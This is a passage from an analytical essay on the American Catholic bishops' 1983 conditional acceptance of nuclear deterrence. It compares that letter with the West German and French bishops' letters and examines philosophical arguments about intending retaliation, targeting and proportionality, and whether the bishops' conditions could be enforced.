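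A stronger reason to distrust the bargaining-chip defence is that it can justify almost anything. The more a weapon frightens the other side, the more it is worth in a trade, so a government could present its most threatening planned missile as the best step toward disarmament. A government that has said in advance what it would trade the missile for deserves more belief than one that only hopes to trade it. Even so, nobody can check the claim until the talks have ended, long after the government has paid for the missile. The objection from stability avoids this problem because it does not depend on how negotiations turn out.

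The two tests give different results for the Pershing II. NATO had linked the missile to negotiations from the start. In November 1981 Reagan offered specific terms: he would cancel it, along with new cruise missiles, if the Soviet Union dismantled its intermediate-range missiles, including the mobile SS-20s. The bishops supported the talks, and they conceded in paragraph 154 that deterring a nuclear attack in Europe might require nuclear weapons for a time.

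Hollenbach, on the other side, feared that the missile would push the Soviet Union toward firing on warning, which the bishops hoped to prevent. There were too few Pershing IIs to destroy the Soviet Union's more than a thousand missile silos, but they might have hit command posts before anyone there could give an order. Someone applying the bishops' criteria had to weigh a better chance of disarmament against a more dangerous crisis, and the bishops did not say which should count for more. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate these missiles, which supports the negotiators' side of the argument, though deploying them may still have been reckless.

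### A halt and a test ban

A bilateral halt would stop the additions that the bishops wanted people to scrutinise, but some new weapons may be safer than old ones. If a government replaced a silo missile carrying ten warheads with ten small mobile missiles carrying one each, it would have the same number of warheads and fewer reasons to shoot first. A strict halt on new systems would forbid this replacement. One could also argue that governments would lose the incentive to reduce their arsenals once they had secured their present levels. The bishops answered this second objection by also asking for deep cuts, but they left the first open.

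In footnote 85, the bishops described the moral imperative as stopping the arms race and beginning disarmament, and accepted that people could pursue it in many ways. They explained that they had chosen their own wording because they did not want to be identified with a particular political initiative or have their words used against one. Still, the halt they recommended was nearly the same as the one the freeze movement demanded. A Catholic could reject this recommendation and keep the criteria, as long as he had another way of stopping the arms race.

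The test ban gives the clearest result of the four. Both sides would keep their existing weapons, but neither could introduce a radically new warhead with much confidence that it worked. The bishops also wanted the United States to ratify two treaties it had already signed, the 1974 treaty restricting weapons tests and the 1976 treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes.

The main objection to a test ban is that a government would slowly lose confidence in its old warheads. But this would matter more to a country planning a first strike, which needs almost every warhead to work, than to one that only wants to retaliate and can tolerate many failures. A test ban therefore suits a policy of sufficiency, and an official who thought it intolerable would probably want more than sufficiency.

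### The West German and French letters

Two other bishops' conferences set conditions that year. Winters's *After Tension, Detente* (1984) found that none of the Western European conferences had called for dismantling the arsenals immediately and unilaterally, and that all of them regarded the right to keep nuclear weapons as temporary, though they disagreed about the terms.

The West German bishops published *Gerechtigkeit schafft Frieden* (Justice Creates Peace) on 18 April 1983, two weeks before the American vote. Hans-Richard Reuter, a Protestant theologian, compares the two letters in *Konfession und Ethik in der Friedensverantwortung der Kirchen*, a study of the churches' teaching on peace. The German bishops spoke of morally tolerating deterrence under the "strictest conditions", as long as nobody could give it up at once without a replacement. Existing or planned military means must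 not make war easier to fight or more likely. A country may have no more of them than it needs to prevent war, and all of them must be compatible with effective reductions on both sides.

The German criteria closely resemble the American ones, and Reuter traces several of the common points to the January meeting at the Vatican. Some of the differences favour the German version. The Germans applied their conditions to weapons already in service, whereas the American test of direction covers only new ones. But the Germans required only that a weapon be compatible with disarmament, while the Americans asked whether it would help or hinder disarmament. A missile that had no effect on the negotiations would therefore meet the German condition, but the American test would give no reason to favour it.

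The German bishops also differed on the purpose of deterrence, which they accepted as a means of preventing every war, conventional as well as nuclear. Their country was densely populated and the fighting would have begun there, so even a conventional war could have destroyed it. A West German could reasonably find the American bishops' limit on nuclear threats too strict, since it might leave his country more open to a tank invasion.

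The German bishops then declined to apply their criteria to the missiles due to arrive in their own country. They held that the Church's teaching office extends only to moral principles and criteria. Reuter reports that this was especially disappointing because the criteria suited the question so well. His deeper complaint is that the bishops accepted the declared purpose of deterrence without examining whether it really prevented war. Langendoerfer (1983) was more sympathetic, and thought the bishops wanted both to calm the public's unease about security policy and to strengthen it. The American bishops went further than the Germans on the missiles, but only in a footnote and by relying on other people's expertise.

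The French bishops adopted *Gagner la paix* (Winning the Peace) by 93 votes to 2 at Lourdes in November, according to Time's *Shared Resolve*, which contrasted their firm support for deterrence with the American call for a halt. *Ganar la Paz* (1984), a translation of the letter by the Spanish defence college CESEDEN, lists their four conditions. Deterrence must serve only defence. The country must avoid over-arming, and it has enough arms once its threat makes aggression unreasonable. It must take every precaution against error and against intervention by a madman or terrorist. It must also pursue a constructive policy for peace.

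None of these is a test for new weapons. The requirement of a constructive policy comes closest to the American criterion of direction, but a government could perhaps satisfy it with diplomacy and foreign aid while keeping every warhead. The French called deterrence an emergency solution, "eminently provisional", and supported gradual disarmament by both sides, but they did not make the approval of each missile depend on disarmament.

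They were also answering a different question, whether a country whose life, identity or freedom is threatened may reply with a counter-threat, even a nuclear one. They had in mind the 1930s, when the democracies gave in to Hitler's demands one after another, and they feared that the Soviet Union could win in the same way without fighting. They argued that a country forced to choose between surrender and a counter-threat takes the lesser evil, without pretending that it is doing good. This is close to the old argument for toleration, although they called the result "legitimate". They had read the American letter and called it a cry of alarm, but they did not think the situation had become so bad that Catholics should abandon the Second Vatican Council's practical judgment.

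The French bishops' conditions suited France's arsenal. Winters counts 34 bombers and 98 missile warheads, with eighteen missiles on land and sixteen single-warhead missiles on each of five submarines. France could have claimed far more plausibly than the United States to meet the American bishops' test of sufficiency. But the French bishops acknowledged that this small force relied on a strategy of targeting cities, whose destruction the council had condemned, and they tried to get around this by distinguishing between making the threat and carrying it out. The United States had a far larger arsenal but denied having such a strategy.

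### The administration's defence of its policy

Before the final vote, Reagan's officials defended their policy to the bishops in writing, and the bishops cited much of this defence in their footnotes. Clark wrote in January 1983 that the United States targeted the Soviet armed forces and the industry that could sustain a war. In his annual report to Congress that February, Weinberger ruled out using nuclear weapons deliberately to destroy populations. He also wrote to O'Connor, the former Navy chaplain on Bernardin's committee, about steps to reduce the chance of unauthorised firing. On disarmament, the administration could point to Reagan's offer on intermediate-range missiles and his May 1982 proposal that both sides cut their ballistic missile warheads by at least a third.

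Officials could fairly say that they satisfied part of paragraph 191, since they were negotiating for deep cuts and working on command and control. The bishops gave them guarded credit. They wrote that the American proposals in Geneva "are said to be designed to achieve deep cuts" and hoped that the government would pursue them in a way that achieved those cuts.

The rest of the administration's case was weaker. The bishops required the government to show that the MX was stabilising and that adding it made warhead cuts more likely, and an offer to cut warheads showed neither. The administration also had no agreement to halt new systems and no comprehensive test ban. It accepted deterrence as sound policy and wanted lower numbers on terms it thought safe. The bishops accepted deterrence only as a policy to be phased out, and on that view a government could negotiate sincerely and still be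 wrong to buy the missile.

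## Whether one may threaten what one may never do

The bishops' criteria tell a government what kind of deterrent it may keep. They would not matter if every nuclear deterrent depended on a plan for mass murder, because nobody may keep such a plan, however small it is and however soon he means to give it up. Many critics thought that deterrence did depend on one. Their argument runs:

1. It is always wrong to destroy a city and its people.
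2. It is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, even if one intends to do it only in certain circumstances.
3. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence intends to destroy the enemy's cities if the enemy attacks.
4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong, even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a missile.

McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls this the "Deontologist's Argument", after the ethical view that some acts are wrong whatever good comes of them. He considers it the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against the policy, so a person can find a flaw in one of the argument's steps without supporting deterrence.

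### What the bishops ruled about using nuclear weapons

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops agreed that destroying a city is always wrong, even in retaliation. They wrote in paragraph 147 that it is permissible "under no circumstances", and explained in paragraph 149 that they had put this ruling first because nuclear weapons had so badly strained the protection of civilians.

Their ruling against starting a nuclear war has a different basis. A NATO commander who fired one small nuclear shell at a column of tanks in an empty valley would kill no civilians, so he would respect the rule of discrimination. The bishops still thought this would be wrong, because the exchange would probably escalate beyond control. In paragraph 150 they wrote that they could not see any situation that would justify it. But this ruling depends on a forecast of how a nuclear battle would go, so it does not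 bind Catholics in conscience.

The bishops stopped short of forbidding limited retaliation, in which a country answers a small nuclear attack with another small one, but they asked six questions about it in paragraph 158. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening, whether leaders could make precise decisions with little time and fragmentary information, and whether commanders could keep to selected targets amid the destruction. The other three questions concerned computer errors, deaths in the millions, and the later effects of radiation and famine. Until somebody answered these questions, the bishops would remain "highly skeptical" that a nuclear war could stay limited, and they put the burden of proof on those who thought it could.

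In paragraph 161 the bishops came closer to a ban on using nuclear weapons. They found no moral justification for the risk of crossing from conventional to nuclear war. But a country that retaliates against a nuclear attack does not cross that line, because its enemy already has. The bishops therefore left open the possibility that a government may morally answer such an attack by striking a military target far from any town. If it may do that, it may also intend to.

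### An exception for emergencies

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer allowed one exception to the ban on attacking civilians. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he described a "supreme emergency", a danger that is both close and unusually horrifying. His main example was Britain after the fall of France, when a Nazi victory looked possible and bombing cities was almost the only way to hit Germany. He did not excuse the bombing that continued after Britain had other means and was winning. John Rawls, another American political philosopher, similarly held in *Dissent* that the limits on how leaders fight bind them except in "times of extreme crisis".

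Walzer applied the same idea to nuclear deterrence. He thought the threat was immoral but that governments were still permitted to make it, because they had no other practical protection against a rival making the same threat. He accepted the whole argument against deterrence except the assumption that a government must never do wrong.

The bishops did make that assumption, asking Catholics in the letter's summary to be willing "not to intend or to do moral evil even to save our own lives". Walzer's exception also fits deterrence badly. Britain's emergency lasted about two years, but by 1983 the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons for thirty-four. Walzer himself wrote that deterrence had made the emergency permanent, and he concluded that governments must take opportunities to escape from it, even at some risk. This is close to the bishops' condition, but Walzer used it to excuse a kind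 of wrong that the bishops did not believe could be excused.

### Whether it is wrong to intend what one hopes never to do

The Jesuit moral theologian Richard McCormick gives an everyday example in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention*, his survey of the Catholic positions. A man who says he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis is already morally an adulterer, even if the weather turns out to be good.

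In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka agreed that the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which says it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, looks obvious. If I decide to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, and he never insults me again, I am as bad, or nearly as bad, as if I had killed him. But Kavka argued that the principle fails in the case of deterrence.

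People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want what it will bring, but a government may intend to retaliate with no wish to do so. It forms the intention in order to prevent an attack, and if it succeeds, the occasion for retaliating never arises. Kavka added that some intentions have "autonomous effects", which occur whether or not anyone acts on the intention. The Soviet Union refrains from attacking because it believes that the Americans intend to retaliate. If we judge the intention only by the intended act, we leave out this effect, which is its most important one.

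He worked this out for what he called a Special Deterrent Situation, in which four things are true:

- A government will probably have to form a real intention to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack. A bluff would probably not work.
- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harm threatened is about as great as the harm prevented, or smaller.
- If the attack came anyway, the government would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

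Kavka assumed that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, one should do the most useful thing if it involves only a small risk of committing an atrocity. It follows that the government should form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong.

Kavka also argues, more strangely, that a good and rational president cannot form the intention to retaliate, because he knows he would have decisive reasons not to fire when the time came. The president would first have to make himself a worse person, perhaps through re-education that taught him to care more about punishing the guilty than about sparing the innocent. Kavka thinks it could be right for him to try, and that a president already bad enough to hold the intention might do wrong by reforming himself.

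The philosopher David Gauthier argued instead that if it is rational to form the intention, it must also be rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka against him. Most people would find Gauthier's conclusion harder to accept, because it implies that it would be rational for a president to kill millions of people after deterrence had failed, when their deaths could no longer protect anybody.

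Kavka's argument is less damaging to the Catholic position than it may seem. He acknowledged that his paradoxes can be blocked by absolutely forbidding people to intend wrong as well as to do it, and the bishops forbade both. Kavka thought this view too one-sided to reflect what most people believe about morality, since it gives so little weight to the lives the intention might save. He also thought that Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher who used the principle that one may not intend wrong against nuclear weapons, had shown only one side of a paradox. They disagree about whether an intention is wrong because of what it leads to or because of what it commits a person to.

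It is also doubtful that nuclear deterrence meets Kavka's condition that the intention be very likely to work. If deterrence has a one in a hundred chance of failing each year, it has about a one in three chance of failing within forty years. John Paul II told UNESCO in 1980 that nuclear weapons had probably prevented a major war, but that we must ask whether they always will. Even someone who accepts Kavka's reasoning therefore has grounds for wanting deterrence to end fairly soon.

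### Whether a government could deter without the intention

Most Catholic defenders of deterrence accepted that it is wrong to intend what it is wrong to do, but they denied that deterrence requires a government to intend to destroy cities.

The government might be bluffing. Suppose the president has privately decided never to fire. Soviet leaders do not know this, so they stay deterred, and he intends nothing wrong. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), an article in the Catholic journal Blackfriars, reported Kenny's opinion that even a well-known book of Catholic essays against deterrence had not quite refuted this theory.

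The legal philosopher John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and Grisez gave the fullest reply in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that the United States, Britain and France all based their security on threats to destroy cities, either one at a time in exchange for their own or in a final act of retaliation. They denied that this was a bluff, because a nation's threat is a public policy that a great many people maintain, and one person's private reservation does not change it.

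British practice shows what a bluff would involve. Each prime minister writes sealed orders for the commanders of the missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has destroyed the government. A prime minister could secretly write "do not fire", but the crews would still train to launch and would have to be ready to obey an order to fire. He would keep his own conscience clean by asking several hundred sailors to intend a launch that he did not. In paragraph 137, the bishops had asked whether the threat involves officials, soldiers or the citizens they defend. If it involves all of them, a bluff by the prime minister alone would not make the threat acceptable.

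Others, including the Jesuit theologian John Connery, argued that merely possessing the weapons is enough to deter, and that a government need not intend to use them. Connery also thought that officers could use smaller, short-range nuclear weapons discriminately, so a government could keep those with a clear conscience as long as it meant to use them that way. John Langan, another Jesuit, replied that if a government had firmly decided never to use its weapons, possessing them would be useless and needlessly provocative. According to McCormick, Grisez answered that the suggestion might have helped if somebody had made it before the United States adopted its actual policy.

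An old cavalry sword over the fireplace implies no intention to use it, but American missiles had assigned targets and crews on duty ready to launch them. Francis Meehan, a Catholic moral theologian, argued that an individual may own a weapon without intending to use it, whereas a state's intention is built into its chains of command, operating procedures and computers, and no single person controls it.

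Michael Novak also located the intention in the system rather than in anyone's mind, and he used the idea to defend deterrence. He described the deterrent as a system built to show that it is ready for use, and he thought its threat morally sound because its purpose is to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. McCormick asked, in effect, how somebody can maintain a system whose whole point is readiness to fire without being ready to fire it. His objection seems right to me in substance. The wish to prevent a war is good, but the government pursues it by intending to retaliate, and as Jordan Bishop (1988) states in *The Crime of Deterrence*, a praiseworthy end does not justify means that are evil in themselves.

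### Aiming only at military forces

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian at Princeton, tried a different solution. He agreed that a government may never attack civilians or intend to. He imagined a country that ended reckless driving by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Even if no baby were harmed, he thought, the scheme would be wrong because it used the babies to control the drivers.

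Ramsey proposed that governments aim their nuclear weapons only at military forces. A large war fought this way would still kill huge numbers of civilians as an unintended side effect, and he thought the prospect of those deaths might be enough to deter.

Walzer replied that if a government counts on these deaths to frighten its enemy, they are no longer a side effect. Ramsey's bumper analogy shows the difficulty, because a driver who is careful because babies happen to be on the pavement is in a different position from one whose government has arranged for them to be there.

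Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist who had studied since the early 1950s how to protect nuclear forces from surprise attack, thought Walzer had misread Ramsey. In his view, Ramsey was describing how two countries already at war might be kept from attacking cities, not how to prevent the war. But Wohlstetter admitted that Ramsey had sometimes recommended a "studied ambiguity" about whether the United States would answer an attack on its cities in kind. Such ambiguity is still meant to make the enemy fear for his cities.

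To test whether a deterrent relies on the deaths of civilians, suppose Soviet leaders could move every civilian out of danger overnight. If American planners would be alarmed that this weakened their deterrent, they had been relying on those deaths.

Grisez thought the prospect of killing millions of innocent people was essential to the American deterrent, whatever the missiles were aimed at. He had some official support from Robert McNamara, who as secretary of defense in the 1960s had described an adequate deterrent as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population. Wohlstetter answered that McNamara used this figure mainly to stop his own generals from asking for more money, and that American war plans had always included military targets. He also believed that Soviet leaders valued their military power more than the lives of bystanders, so a threat to their forces alone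 would deter them. If he was right, a government could deter without intending to kill civilians, but neither he nor Grisez could show what Soviet leaders feared most.

### The assurances, and sixty targets in Moscow

The bishops treated the problem partly as a question of fact. Because they held that nobody may intend to kill the innocent, a principle they repeated in paragraph 178, they asked the Reagan administration whether American policy included such an intention. Officials said it did not.

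The most careful of these answers is Clark's assurance to Bernardin that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". He insisted that the last two words had no hidden meaning. He also explained that the administration would not declare cities off limits because the Soviet government might then move its forces into them. This is a reasonable military argument, but it means that the United States was prepared to strike inside cities.

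In paragraph 179 the bishops accepted that these statements satisfied the rule of discrimination, "in principle at least". By their own standards the evidence was thin, because they had observed in paragraph 165 that American plans changed much less than American announcements, and Clark's letter was an announcement. They accepted on trust the one fact their absolute prohibition depended on, though they could not see the war plan itself and may have had no better evidence.

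They then shifted the main weight of their criticism to proportionality, and the 60 military targets in Moscow show why.

The Hiroshima bomb destroyed about 4.7 square miles. Sixty explosions of that size would destroy some 280 square miles, and Moscow covered roughly 340 square miles inside its ring road. The smallest warheads on American long-range missiles were considerably more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. If the United States struck each of the sixty targets with a separate warhead, it would leave very little of the city.

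Suppose planners chose far fewer targets and struck only six in Moscow, with weapons no larger than the Hiroshima bomb. Moscow had about eight million people, or on average about 110,000 in every 4.7 square miles, the area each bomb would destroy. The six explosions would destroy the homes of more than 600,000 people, even if every target were a genuine military headquarters.

The United States could not have hit all 40,000 targets in the whole Soviet Union separately, because it had only somewhat more than 20,000 warheads of all kinds. The figure shows how much planners were willing to call military. It also shows why accuracy does not solve the problem. If the United States struck one target in ten and killed only a thousand people at each, remarkably few for a nuclear weapon, it would kill four million. The bishops made this point in paragraph 183, warning that even "discriminating" weapons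 would together kill very large numbers.

Wohlstetter thought such reasoning assumed the worst. A general need not destroy every military target and could choose those furthest from towns. Weapons had also become much more accurate, so an attacker could use smaller explosions or even conventional ones. He complained that the published estimates did not test what a careful attacker could do. In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that 80 one-megaton warheads aimed at American oil refineries would kill about five million people, and that a similar attack on Soviet refineries would kill 840,000. Both estimates assumed that the attacker made no effort to spare anyone.

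He was right that a government could plan a much more restrained attack, but the bishops were judging their own government's policy. US officials had told them that the government hoped to keep any nuclear exchange limited and was prepared to "retaliate in a massive way if necessary".

That admission revives the argument about wrongful intention. In the letter's summary, the bishops forbade intending any use of nuclear weapons that violates either discrimination or proportionality. They judged in paragraph 182 that strikes on military targets in heavily populated areas could well be disproportionate. If officials intended to retaliate massively when necessary, they seem to have intended what the bishops had forbidden. Moving from discrimination to proportionality therefore did not solve the bishops' problem.

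Judging American plans by whether they were disproportionate, rather than by whether they were meant to kill civilians, changed how certain the bishops' conclusion had to be. A plan to kill civilians is wrong without exception, whereas people can disagree about whether a particular plan is disproportionate. The bishops could therefore criticise American plans severely without having to condemn the whole deterrent. McCormick writes that, unlike the earlier drafts, the final letter did not enter the question of intention. This is a little too strong, because the bishops stated the rule on intention twice, though they did not apply it to the answer that officials had given them.

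### Whether so many prohibitions would leave a deterrent at all

Strategists and conservative Catholics objected, from the opposite direction, that the bishops had forbidden so many uses of nuclear weapons that keeping the weapons would no longer deter anybody.

*The Morality of Deterrence*, Crisis Magazine's critique of the second draft, started from the premise that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. Soviet leaders hold back because they expect the Americans to be able and willing to retaliate. If Americans came to believe that they must never retaliate, the willingness would disappear, even if every missile stayed in its silo. The critique focused less on the danger of a sudden nuclear attack than on blackmail. A bolder Soviet Union might start more conventional wars, or make unjust demands on the United States and weaker countries.

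Wohlstetter made the same objection more sharply in Commentary in June 1983, and defended his article in a letter to The New York Review of Books. As he read the bishops, the United States could keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent but could not aim them at civilians or plan to fight a nuclear war. In his view, aiming at soldiers and weapons could only mean planning to fight such a war. He could not see what was left to aim at, or how a country could fool the Soviet Union with a threat while telling the whole world that it would never carry it out.

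The bishops' final text allows a milder reading, because it does not absolutely forbid a single strike on an isolated military target after a nuclear attack. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny distinguishes people who defend nuclear deterrence because some uses of the weapons may be legitimate from those who defend possession but rule out every use. Wohlstetter's objection is very strong against the second group but weaker against the first, to which the bishops barely belong.

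Langan had argued that because we can imagine a legitimate use, such as an attack on warships at sea, possessing nuclear weapons must be permissible in principle. McCormick agreed that one can imagine such cases, but asked whether they could justify an arsenal that had nothing to do with them. If the United States needed nuclear weapons only for fleets and remote airfields, it might have managed with a few dozen, but it had more than 20,000. The bishops could escape the charge of inconsistency by defending a very small arsenal, but they had accepted a very large one, if only for a time.

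Another reply is that the missiles would deter the Soviets whatever the bishops taught, because no Soviet general could be sure that an American president would obey the bishops. They had already granted that a similar uncertainty helped to protect NATO. The reply is probably right, but it is an odd one for a moral teacher to rely on, because deterrence then works best if people ignore the teaching. The bishops had told Christians not to carry out orders to kill non-combatants deliberately. If Catholics in the missile crews took this seriously, the threat would become less certain, and Soviet officials could learn of the instruction by reading the letter.

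Joseph O'Hare, the editor of America, thought Catholics had become too preoccupied with pure intentions to look at the choices available. He defended the existing deterrent as the least dangerous of them and urged the United States to begin reducing arms on its own initiative. McCormick saw the weakness in this argument, which is that the United States might suffer something terrible if it disarmed but might do something terrible if it kept the deterrent. A Catholic cannot simply weigh these dangers against each other, because he is responsible for what he does in a way that he is not for what others do to him.

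Conservatives also complained that the condition gave the Soviet Union too much power. The magazine and Novak both pointed out that, under Krol's test, the American deterrent could become immoral just because Soviet leaders refused to negotiate. The bishops largely met this objection in the final letter by asking whether each new American weapon helped or hindered disarmament. The United States could pass that test through its own choices, though it could not complete disarmament alone.

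Finnis, Boyle and Grisez agreed with the conservatives that a nuclear deterrent needs a real will to use it, and concluded that the West must give it up. They admitted that this would not be safe. An essay in The New York Review of Books quotes their dilemma, in which ordinary morality both requires the West to oppose the Soviets and forbids it to intend to kill innocent people. They held that the prohibition comes first. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* called this the Catholic case for surrender.

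James Turner Johnson reviewed the book for Commonweal in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance* and found it compelling but wrong. He thought the three men had confused the just-war protection of non-combatants, which developed over time and for practical reasons, with the absolute commandment not to kill the innocent. If Johnson is right, the argument against deterrence fails at its first step. But that would not help the bishops, who also taught that the protection of non-combatants is universally binding.

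### Whether a good direction could cure a bad intention

Grisez (1982) had already argued in *If the Present United States Nuclear Deterrent Is Evil*, much as he did against Krol, that a country may not keep an evil deterrent until both sides disarm. The 1987 book takes the same view. Its targets include the excuse that deterrence is a step towards disarmament, according to the publisher's description reproduced by the bookseller World of Books.

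Suppose a man has resolved to burn down a rival's house, with the family asleep inside, if the rival ever takes his largest customer. He also expects to sell his business within five years, after which he will have no reason to do it. The planned sale does not make his resolution any less wicked in the meantime.

Someone who shares Walzer's or Kavka's view can give more importance to whether a government is moving away from deterrence. For Walzer, a government that is trying to stop relying on it has a better excuse for its threat. For Kavka, a shorter period of deterrence carries less risk of a massacre. The bishops could not use either argument to excuse an intention to kill the innocent, because they believed that good ends cannot justify immoral means.

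The bishops' condition makes better sense as an answer to a question about risk. Suppose engineers find that a dam above a town is unsafe. Emptying it at once would flood the town, so they lower the water a little each month. They do not intend to drown anyone, and the townspeople can reasonably accept the danger while the water is falling, though they would be foolish to accept it forever. A government that keeps nuclear weapons without any plan to massacre civilians is in a similar position. It exposes people to the risk of an accident or an uncontrolled war, and whether it may do so depends partly on how long the danger will last.

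The bishops could therefore accept deterrence only if the United States did not intend to kill the innocent and was using deterrence as a step toward disarmament, so that the danger would be temporary. If Clark's assurance was false, no amount of disarmament could make the policy acceptable while that intention lasted.

A government can also make progress on disarmament while its intentions get worse. A country with thousands of accurate warheads can at least claim to aim them at missile silos and bases. As it gives them up, it may decide that the few it has left will frighten an enemy most if aimed at his largest cities. The small French force relied on threatening cities. Wohlstetter warned against this kind of targeting when he criticised strategists who wanted a small force for threatening populations. A government could instead aim a small force at isolated military targets, but a Catholic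 who followed the bishops would have to keep asking what the remaining weapons were for, and more urgently as their number fell.

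## What was to follow if the condition failed

The bishops accepted deterrence on a condition, but they did not say what a Catholic should do if he decided that the purpose of the weapons was unacceptable or that disarmament had stopped. A condition binds people only if they can tell when someone has broken it and know what happens next.

### The parts of a condition

Suppose a fire inspector lets a hotel without sprinklers stay open on condition that the owner installs them. The inspector has to set a measure of what the owner must do, such as fitting sprinklers in every bedroom as well as in the corridors; a date for finishing the work; a judge to decide whether it has been done; and a consequence, which is that the hotel closes if it has not. If any of these is missing, the owner can evade the condition. With no date, he can put off the work indefinitely. With no judge, he can certify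 the work himself, and with no consequence, he can admit that he has done nothing and go on taking guests.

In 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops gave criteria and recommendations for judging whether deterrence met their condition. These were specific enough for people to argue about particular missiles, but vaguest about disarmament as a whole. In the letter's summary, the bishops called deterrence justifiable only together with "resolute determination to pursue arms control and disarmament", and a government can claim to be determined however many missiles it builds.

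The bishops set no date. They wrote that progress must not be delayed and that deterrence was inadequate in the long term, but they did not say how long that was. Hehir, who had done most of the staff work on the letter, still described this part of the condition as "temporal in nature", in an essay quoted in Hollenbach's *Notes on Moral Theology* (1986). The University of Maryland paper *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* points out that the bishops again set no time limit when they returned to the subject in 1993.

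The bishops also did not specify who would judge whether the government had met the condition. In paragraphs 187 and 195 they called for careful public scrutiny of what the government did and offered to take part in the debate. If they meant to be the judges, a finding that the government had failed would be a prudential judgment, which by their own rule in paragraph 10 would not bind any Catholic's conscience.

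Russell Shaw, the conference's secretary for public affairs, pointed to this weakness in a 1985 article for *America*. He thought that judgments on particular weapons depend too much on facts that can change for people to accept them as they accept judgments closer to principle. He wanted the bishops to judge deterrence itself, and his own argument led to rejecting it, even if that meant disarming unilaterally. It was unusual for an official of the conference to disagree in print with both the bishops and the pope.

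The letter also does not state what would follow if the condition failed, because the bishops had dropped Krol's warning that the Church would almost certainly turn to condemnation. Its summary still implies a consequence by calling deterrence justifiable "only" together with a determination to disarm, which makes it unjustifiable without one. A reader can infer that the bishops' acceptance would then end, but not whether they would return to toleration or move to condemnation. That difference might decide whether a Catholic missile officer stayed at his post with a bad conscience or had to leave it.

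The bishops did write a complete condition in paragraph 205, for the independent initiatives they wanted the United States to try.

| Part | Krol on deterrence, 1979 | The bishops on deterrence, 1983 | The bishops on independent initiatives, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Negotiations that give hope of reductions | Criteria and recommendations | A comparable Soviet step |
| Date | None | None | "A defined period of time" |
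| Judge | The Church | Nobody named | The United States, by implication |
| Consequence | Almost certainly condemnation | None stated | The United States may drop the step |

The bishops limited how long a government should take risks for disarmament, but not how long it could accept the risks of keeping its arsenal. They had a reason for the first limit, since a country that takes a risky step alone needs to be able to reverse it, but the risk of keeping the arsenal was much larger.

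If the condition failed, the fault would lie with presidents, legislators and Soviet leaders, few of whom took instruction from Catholic bishops. Whatever consequence the bishops chose, the people most likely to obey would be Catholics in the missile crews and weapons plants, who had not made the policy.

### Why the bishops refused to condemn

Some Catholics had urged the bishops to condemn every aspect of nuclear deterrence, mainly because any use of the weapons, deliberate or accidental, might escalate far out of proportion to any moral purpose. In paragraph 192 the bishops replied that reaching this conclusion "requires highly technical judgments about hypothetical events". This reply is weak because forty paragraphs earlier they had made the same kind of judgment, when they forbade starting a nuclear war because it would probably escalate.

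The bishops gave a better reason in paragraph 174, where they found two concerns in John Paul II's assessment, the danger of nuclear war and the independence of nations, including small ones that need protection from stronger powers. Condemning deterrence might reduce the danger of war but increase the threat to nations' independence, and the bishops were not willing to make that exchange on everybody's behalf.

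The philosopher David Hoekema thought the bishops had to reject deterrence, because they had already accepted every premise of the case against it. Hollenbach quotes his remark that the letter reads like "a subtle kind of syllogism with a trick conclusion". One of those premises was that deterrence apparently rests on an intention to kill non-combatants. But the bishops had accepted the government's assurance that it had no such intention, so Hoekema's charge is only as strong as the case for disbelieving officials.

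In the next few paragraphs the bishops tried to keep anyone from reading their refusal as approval. They repeated that they were deeply sceptical that any use of nuclear weapons could be moral, and argued in paragraph 194 that even a single short-range weapon might cause panic with unpredictable results. They wanted to strengthen the existing political taboo with a moral one.

The bishops then recorded two warnings from Catholics who opposed deterrence, including some fellow bishops. In paragraph 197 they acknowledged the historical evidence that deterrence had not "set in motion substantial processes of disarmament". In paragraph 198 they granted that these critics "rightly raise the concern" that some people might use conditional acceptance to reinforce an arms build-up.

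The first warning is close to an admission that the condition had already failed. The bishops could accept that warning and still accept deterrence only because they were asking whether the government would use deterrence as a step toward disarmament in the future. But the past was the best evidence they had, and they did not explain why they expected the next ten years to be different.

As an example of the second warning, a congressman could vote for a new missile and quote the words "moral acceptance of nuclear deterrence" while leaving out "strictly conditioned". The bishops could complain, but they had not prepared any stronger response. *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986), in the Christian magazine Sojourners, claimed that something like this had happened and that the churches' conditional acceptance had made the relentless growth of the stockpiles possible. This overstates the churches'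 influence, since the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads before the Catholic bishops gave their conditional acceptance. The magazine's milder claim, that conditional acceptance helped the public to acquiesce, is more plausible, although the magazine offered no evidence for it.

### Six bishops ask for a verdict

In November 1985 Gumbleton and five other bishops told the conference's annual meeting in Washington that the government was not meeting the conditions. The others were Walter Sullivan, Leroy Matthiesen, Maurice Dingman, Frank Murphy and Kenneth Untener. According to Hollenbach, they pointed out that the government planned to deploy many new nuclear weapons over the next ten years. It had flight-tested the MX, deployed the Pershing II and was developing the submarine-launched Trident II. All three missiles apparently broke the rule against weapons suited to a first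 strike. The government had also begun research on missile defence, which threatened a new round in the arms race, while the arms talks had made little progress.

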